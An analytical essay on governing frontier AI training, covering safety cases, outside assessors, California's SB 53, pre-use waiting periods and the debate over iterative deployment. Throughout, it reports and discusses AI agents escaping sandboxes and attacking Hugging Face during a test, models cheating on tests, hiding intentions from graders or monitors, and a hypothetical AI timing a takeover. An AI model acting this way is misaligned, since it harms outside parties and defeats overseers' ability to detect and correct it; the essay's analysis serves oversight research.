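On 28 September OpenAI proposed a more demanding kind of gate in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to deploying a system in a given context.

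Training doesn't fit that description well, because the system changes throughout the run. An argument that is sound on the first day might depend on the model being unable to find a gap in its sandbox, but the model may have learned how by the tenth. A safety case for training would need an expiry condition, such as the model passing a certain hacking test, after which the developer would have to make the case again.

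OpenAI's initial guidelines address some of the weaknesses that the summer's incidents exposed. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they include keeping records of agents' actions that nobody can alter, testing every service a model might reach, and pausing a run automatically when a serious alert comes in. Developers should also track whether models recognise tests, and set a level of recognition that blocks further progress. They should hide a model's written reasoning from the software that grades it, because a model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to conceal its intentions.

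The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It now requires a smaller version, an approved safety justification, for every agent task that runs through Control Room. A colleague's approval helps catch mistakes, but someone outside the company would need to see the justifications to know whether they are any good.

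### Who checks the gatekeeper

Most of what the public knows about these gates comes from the companies that operate them. OpenAI is the source for the 35-second stop, the monitor's response in September, the results of its break-out tests and the restored security of its research systems. Some parts of the account of the Hugging Face attack have better support, because METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their own investigations. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

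On 12 September Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four on 16 November. The table draws on thezvi's commentary and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | A limit on its work |
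|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would detect it | A team of six for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers a single run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, and no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

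The arrangement should produce information that outsiders could not get otherwise. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report that refusal.

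Critics object that the assessors have far less access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An employee who wants to report that managers ignored a safety rule is unlikely to do so if OpenAI has to be involved. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also saw the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

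OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some limits are reasonable, since an outsider with full access could leak any of it. A short pilot might also be the quickest way to find out which restrictions are unnecessary.

The choice of questions is a more serious weakness. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The announced assignments also don't include testing the sandboxes or Control Room, although OpenAI relies most on containment during research. If all four assessors reported good results, outsiders would know more about the models' behaviour but would still have to take OpenAI's word that a badly behaved model could not escape.

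In October, Anthropic agreed to an independent assessment by METR, which publicly reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. The finding suggests that the time available for safety work is shrinking, so a company might have preferred to present it in its own way.

Companies also have considerable control over which incidents become public. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI introduced an internal reporting process in September that lets any employee propose that the company disclose an incident. If people disagree, the decision goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which also advises on whether a model is safe enough.

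California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) gives the state a role in checking these claims. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the law lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose evidence about it, and government bodies can verify their claims. This suits a field in which the companies have most of the expertise and any detailed rule might soon be out of date. But verifiers have to understand the evidence, and Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs more capacity for evaluation and better information about serious incidents. The pool of experts is also small. One member of the group that wrote *Trust but Verify* works at Transluce, and another has since joined Anthropic.

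The law has prompted some disclosure. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices meet SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond these legal requirements. It could therefore drop those practices without breaking the law.

California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that the company put growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these claims. If the case goes ahead, it may reveal internal records that none of the four assessors will see.

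### A fixed wait before internal use

A company could also agree not to use a new model for a set time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which Anthropic's chief executive published in November, proposes this as a way to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. It recommends that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for such work. Anthropic will begin with a 14-day wait that applies only to research meant to improve the capabilities of future models.

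In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much the waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people.

| Wait after each new model | Estimated delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 126 days |

The waits add up over several generations of models, but each one delays progress by less than its full length because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. On this estimate, even the longer wait would add about four months. The exact figures depend on a forecast of something that has never happened, but the reason for the small effect seems sound.

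*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) is much harsher. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a decisive level of ability. Six 14-day waits would then total at most 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

A waiting period does have one advantage over a capability threshold, in that outsiders could check it fairly easily. An assessor with access to the company's usage records could see whether anyone had used the model for the forbidden research before the period ended. Nobody would need to agree on what a test result meant, and a model could not shorten the wait by behaving well when it recognised a test.

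But a fixed wait ends on schedule whatever the developer has found. It would serve as a gate only if the model also had to pass specific tests before being used. In his September essay, Amodei suggested a similar system of checkpoints, where a model that reaches a defined level of ability can't advance without evidence that it has particular safety properties.

The wait would also have to cover more than research on future models. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post from the AI Futures Project's notes, warns against delaying public release unless developers also delay development and internal deployment. Anthropic's 14-day wait still lets staff use a new model for other work, and it doesn't restrict testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so such a wait would not have stopped them.

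## The dispute over iterative deployment as a safety strategy

Developers build gates because some failures would do too much harm to be worth learning from. But OpenAI has also argued more broadly that putting models into use makes later models safer. Critics have disputed nearly every step of this argument.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment* in early March 2025. In it, OpenAI gives a case for iterative deployment that comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

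1. AI improves continuously. The first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all mental work about as well as a person, will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.
2. Each system resembles the next closely enough that lessons from one apply to the other.
3. Real use teaches some of these lessons, because nobody can predict every problem from theory.
4. Society adapts to each system and is better prepared for the next.
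5. Therefore, deploying today's system helps to make later ones safe.

The conclusion also requires that people notice the failures and survive them, and that the developer changes course as a result.

OpenAI's support for iterative deployment is conditional. It expects that the risks of some future model may outweigh the benefits, in which case it might test the model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release the model's outputs instead of the model itself. The dispute is therefore largely about how long the argument for iterative deployment will hold, and whether anyone would notice in time when it no longer holds.

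### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

OpenAI contrasts this view with its earlier caution. It says it withheld GPT-2 because it believed AGI would arrive in a single jump, which meant developers could prepare only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous. According to Nolan, Miles Brundage rejects this history, saying that none of the caution depended on expecting a jump and that many security experts thanked OpenAI for it at the time.

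Brundage worries more about the burden of proof. He reads the post as treating concerns as alarmist until there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Suppose testers estimate a 30 percent chance that a new model would seriously help criminals. A company that must be 95 percent sure a model is safe before releasing it would withhold this one, but a company that must be 95 percent sure a model is dangerous before withholding it would release it. Evidence about a new ability is usually thin, so the default will often determine whether a model is released.

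His reading is somewhat harsh. In the same post, OpenAI says the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised, and its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards once a model reaches a threshold, even if no one has been hurt. Still, staff with a 30 percent suspicion could cite the post to support either decision.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) defends the GPT-2 decision as iterative deployment done properly. Critics wanted OpenAI to publish the full model immediately, before anyone knew how people would use it. He argues that OpenAI instead tested the theory that the model was harmless while the company could still stop the release. He overstates that control, since OpenAI could not recall the weights it had already published.

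### Smooth progress and sudden failures

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iteration works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. He doubts that OpenAI's successive models are similar enough. thezvi lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 among the models that already felt like jumps, and argues that safeguards can stop working at a "phase change" even if no single model transforms the world overnight.

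Suppose a sandbox can hold any model that scores below 100 on a test of hacking skill, and each version scores about 10 percent higher than the last. If the first four versions score 80, 88, 97 and 106, only the fourth escapes. A developer that counted only escapes would have had no warning, but one that knew the sandbox's limit would have seen the margin shrink from 20 points to 12 to 3.

Continuity therefore helps a developer that measures the right quantity and knows roughly where the limit is. For many safeguards, nobody knows what to measure or where the limit is. thezvi also expects safeguards to fail just as failure becomes more dangerous, because the same ability can cause both. The fourth version escapes because it is better at hacking, and that skill also lets it do more damage once it is out.

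Concern about abilities that emerge suddenly predates ChatGPT. Stanford CRFM's *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021) warned that risky abilities such as hacking might enable new kinds of misuse before anyone had time to respond.

### Whether society can keep up

OpenAI's fourth premise is plausible for many ordinary changes. Teachers learned to expect essays written by chatbots because their students had chatbots. But a release can shorten the time to adapt. thezvi argues that ChatGPT mainly set off a surge of spending on AI and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. Releases can also help competitors copy a model, and they get the whole industry into the habit of releasing models as soon as they are ready.

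Suppose lawmakers need two years to respond to a new ability, and the next one would normally arrive in three. If a release attracts enough investment to bring the next ability forward to 18 months, lawmakers will know more about the first ability, but the second will arrive six months before they are ready. Nobody has measured how much any release sped up later models, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

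Adapting to AI can itself do harm. thezvi expects companies to take people out of decisions whenever an AI does the work better alone, because companies that refuse will lose to competitors. People could gradually lose control without any misuse or faulty model behaviour, so a developer that monitors only for those problems would miss it.

### Problems that training conceals

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) examines the premise that using a system reveals its problems. Wentworth agrees that people will probably survive if developers can fix AI's dangerous faults by trial and error. He therefore thinks researchers should concentrate on the cases where trial and error fails.

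Sudden jumps and deceptive models are two such cases, but Wentworth also stresses a more ordinary one. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, so they write software that fails silently. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, has a similar effect, because a model can earn approval by making fewer mistakes or by making mistakes that people overlook.

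In the invented example below, reviewers can see 80 faults before training. Training removes 52 of them and makes another 20 harder to notice, so 72 appear to be gone.

| Faults per 1,000 tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Visible to reviewers | 80 | 8 |
| Hidden from reviewers | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 48 |

Reviewers see a 90 percent improvement. The model has only about half as many faults as before, but the number of faults that nobody will report has doubled. If these hidden faults are also the serious ones, the training has made the model more dangerous.

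Trial and error also fails when nobody asks the right question. Wentworth describes an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator for home use. The generator works perfectly, and its plans spread around the world before anyone asks whether it could easily be turned into a bomb. Running it for longer would not have prompted anyone to ask. Asking another AI for advice helps only if people can judge the answer. For example, a medieval lord who had never seen gunpowder would have no safe, easy way to check a warning that it explodes.

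To the objection that organisations have always hidden problems and humanity is still here, Wentworth replies that it was hard to wipe out humanity with 20th-century abilities. That is a fair answer, but his argument is mainly about where researchers should direct their effort. Even if most disasters would occur in worlds where iteration fails, it doesn't follow that we live in one of them. Feedback also comes in degrees. A new audit can expose an existing fault, as when a comparison between groups showed that the hospital algorithm favoured White patients.

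### Lessons from systems that cannot win

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more fundamental objection in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and an online supplement. They divide AI development into "Before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, and "After", when it would succeed if it tried. They argue that developers can learn from failures only in the first period, but their methods have to work in the second.

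The supplement compares this to choosing a colleague, Bob, as dictator of a country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town, where the townspeople could still beat him up and refuse him the job. His good behaviour there would be poor evidence of what he would do with an army. Developers could try to convince an AI in a laboratory that it had a real chance to seize power, but they would then be relying on an untested theory of how the AI thinks, and its more capable successors might think differently.

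Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, answered the book in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (Barak, 2025). In the long discussion that followed, one commenter pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change in conditions doesn't by itself make failure likely. This is a good objection to treating the gap as proof of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers sometimes succeed on the first try, as with some space probes, but they say this takes a solid theory of the system, which AI researchers lack.

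### Barak's reply

Barak doesn't think AI will be safe by default. He thinks that if developers fail, they will fail repeatedly, and the failures will grow before any could kill everyone, so humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all".

In his version of the story, Bob starts as an intern, becomes a manager, and may later run a town and then a province. At each stage he has real power and opportunities to abuse it. For Yudkowsky and Soares to be right, Barak argues, a series of Bobs would have to hide their intentions perfectly while making mistakes in everything else. Each would also have to pass up chances to pursue its own aims so that a successor could take over. He adds that OpenAI's research has already found some tendency towards covert action in current models, so people can measure it.

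Barak also objects to treating AI as a single agent, because many copies of many companies' models will be running and some should give themselves away. If 1,000 copies each had an independent 0.5 percent chance of doing so, there would be a more than 99 percent chance that at least one would. But copies of one model are not independent, and if they all reason the same way, they may all decide to wait. Variety among companies therefore supports Barak's argument more than the number of copies does.

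Finally, Barak expects a long progression between today's models and any model able to take over. A model might match a top human hacker, then a top team, and later a powerful state. He cites METR's measurements, in which the length of task that models can complete roughly quadruples each year. In June 2026, Anthropic estimated that this length was doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold a year. Even when growth is smooth, each year's gain is larger than the last. At the rate Barak cites, a task length of one hour would grow by three hours in the first year and by 48 in the third.

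### The answers to Barak

Yudkowsky replied that methods must still work in both periods, even if the move from one to the other is continuous. Another commenter described a repeated game that humanity can lose only once. The developer may improve its methods after each model, but earlier successes do not make up for a failure with the next one.

How bad this is depends on whether the risk falls or rises from one generation of models to the next. The figures below are invented.

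| Chance of an unrecoverable failure | Chance of surviving five generations | Chance of surviving ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5% in every generation | 77% | 60% |
| 5% at first, then halving each time | 91% | 90% |
| 0.1% at first, then doubling each time | 97% | 28% |

The last row has the best odds over five generations and by far the worst over ten. Barak would answer that smaller failures would reveal the rising risk along the way. One reply was that current methods make disasters less likely but no less severe, so a developer might see few of these smaller failures.

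Another reply is that models might reliably hide bad intentions once they reach capability level X, but be unable to take over until a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then catch and study only models below X, and would have to hope that the lessons held all the way to Y. Models just below X would be the most informative, but also the hardest to catch. Barak accepts that such scheming is among the hardest things to study, but still expects research on current models to be useful.

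A third commenter described a model in which an AI's chance of a successful takeover rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI attempts a takeover when it believes the chance has reached 23 percent. It behaves perfectly for the first 22 days. Developers might trick it into overestimating its chances by five points, so that it acts on day 18. They would catch it 82 percent of the time, but would be taking an 18 percent risk of disaster for a single observation. Barak objected that an AI with hidden aims would probably want other things too, and would pursue some of them earlier.

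One commenter, who had apparently worked on the same study of covert behaviour as Barak, expects observed misbehaviour to fall to zero, which would look like progress, as models get better at recognising tests and developers train against whatever they catch. The discussion also describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. A company underinvests in solving a problem it has seen, applies a partial fix when the problem starts to hurt the product, and then builds a more capable model whose remaining faults are harder to detect.

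Other critics accept that progress is continuous but think it will be too fast. Barak himself gives an example in which AI trains its own successors, each using half the computing power of the last. If the first takes eight months to train, the second takes four and the third two, and the infinite series would finish within 16 months. A developer that needs three months to find and fix a fault would fall behind at the third model. Barak doubts this will happen, because further gains will probably require new chips and data centres. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up work on Anthropic's models makes the scenario somewhat less remote.

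Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI with largely benign motives could develop dangerous ones during deployment, and that these could become widespread. This would be a problem for both release gates and iterative deployment. A model might deserve to pass its gate and still become dangerous afterwards, and developers would need to monitor it in use even though that use would be creating the danger.

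### What the incidents of 2026 support

Barak made his forecast about nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and events since he wrote fit it fairly well. There was a series of failures, some of them serious, and people survived them. A commenter on *lc's shortform*, a forum thread, lists two warnings that came before the break-in. In April, Anthropic's Mythos showed that it could escape a sandbox when told to. METR then reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests at the highest rate METR had measured. After the break-in in July, OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its controls.

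The attack also bears on a prediction by one of Barak's critics, a forecaster who worked on the *AI 2027* scenario. He did not expect an AI to scheme against its developer, take over the developer's data centre and do further damage before someone caught it. If he did expect such incidents, especially repeated ones, he would expect several chances to learn. The Hugging Face attack is only a partial match, because OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, not plotting against OpenAI. But they did compromise some of OpenAI's own systems, which is closer to a useful warning than he expected.

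Other facts support the critics. The earlier warnings did not prevent the attack. An outside company suffered the damage and disclosed it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. Another agent reached the internet in September, after OpenAI had tightened its rules. Developers were learning, but only after models had got past their controls.

These incidents are also weak evidence for public release as a safety strategy. They arose during testing, training and staff use, so OpenAI could have learned the same lessons without any customers. The flattering version of GPT-4o is a better example of learning from public use, but that fault was common and easy to reverse.

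The incidents also do not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who never denied that weaker models would fail visibly. Some of Barak's critics predict that a sufficiently capable model would give no warning, and they can say that the models of 2026 were not capable enough to wait before misbehaving. That reply is consistent with their view, but it makes the view very hard to test.

### What evidence could settle

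Several of the disagreements are about facts that developers could investigate before they build a much more capable model.

| Question | Result that would favour deploying and learning | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Do safeguards carry over to the next model? | Researchers predict how well each will work, and are usually right | Safeguards fail when researchers expected them to hold |
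| Does training remove misbehaviour or hide it? | Checks that played no part in training show the same improvement | Only the checks used in training improve |
| Do models learn to hide before they can do great harm? | Monitors catch as many planted faults in stronger models as in weaker ones | Monitors catch fewer as the possible harm grows |
| Is there time to learn? | Developers fix serious faults well before the next model arrives | The next model arrives first |

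The second test is probably the easiest to start now. In the example with 100 faults, a separate audit that could detect the hidden faults would show that their number had doubled, as long as the developer never trained the model to pass that audit.

None of these tests would show how an AI behaves when it really could take over. Barak complains that no evidence from weaker models seems able to change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds. One sceptical commenter did say his expectations would shift if models almost never failed safety tests within their abilities, or if researchers fully understood how the smallest version of GPT-2 works. He said even these results probably wouldn't change his overall view.

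A commenter asked Barak, who advocates iterative deployment, for the least worrying event that he would expect to lead to a pause in development. The answer matters for thezvi's position because he supports iterative deployment for now, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. OpenAI has stopped temporarily after an incident, but it has not yet had to decide whether to stop permanently.
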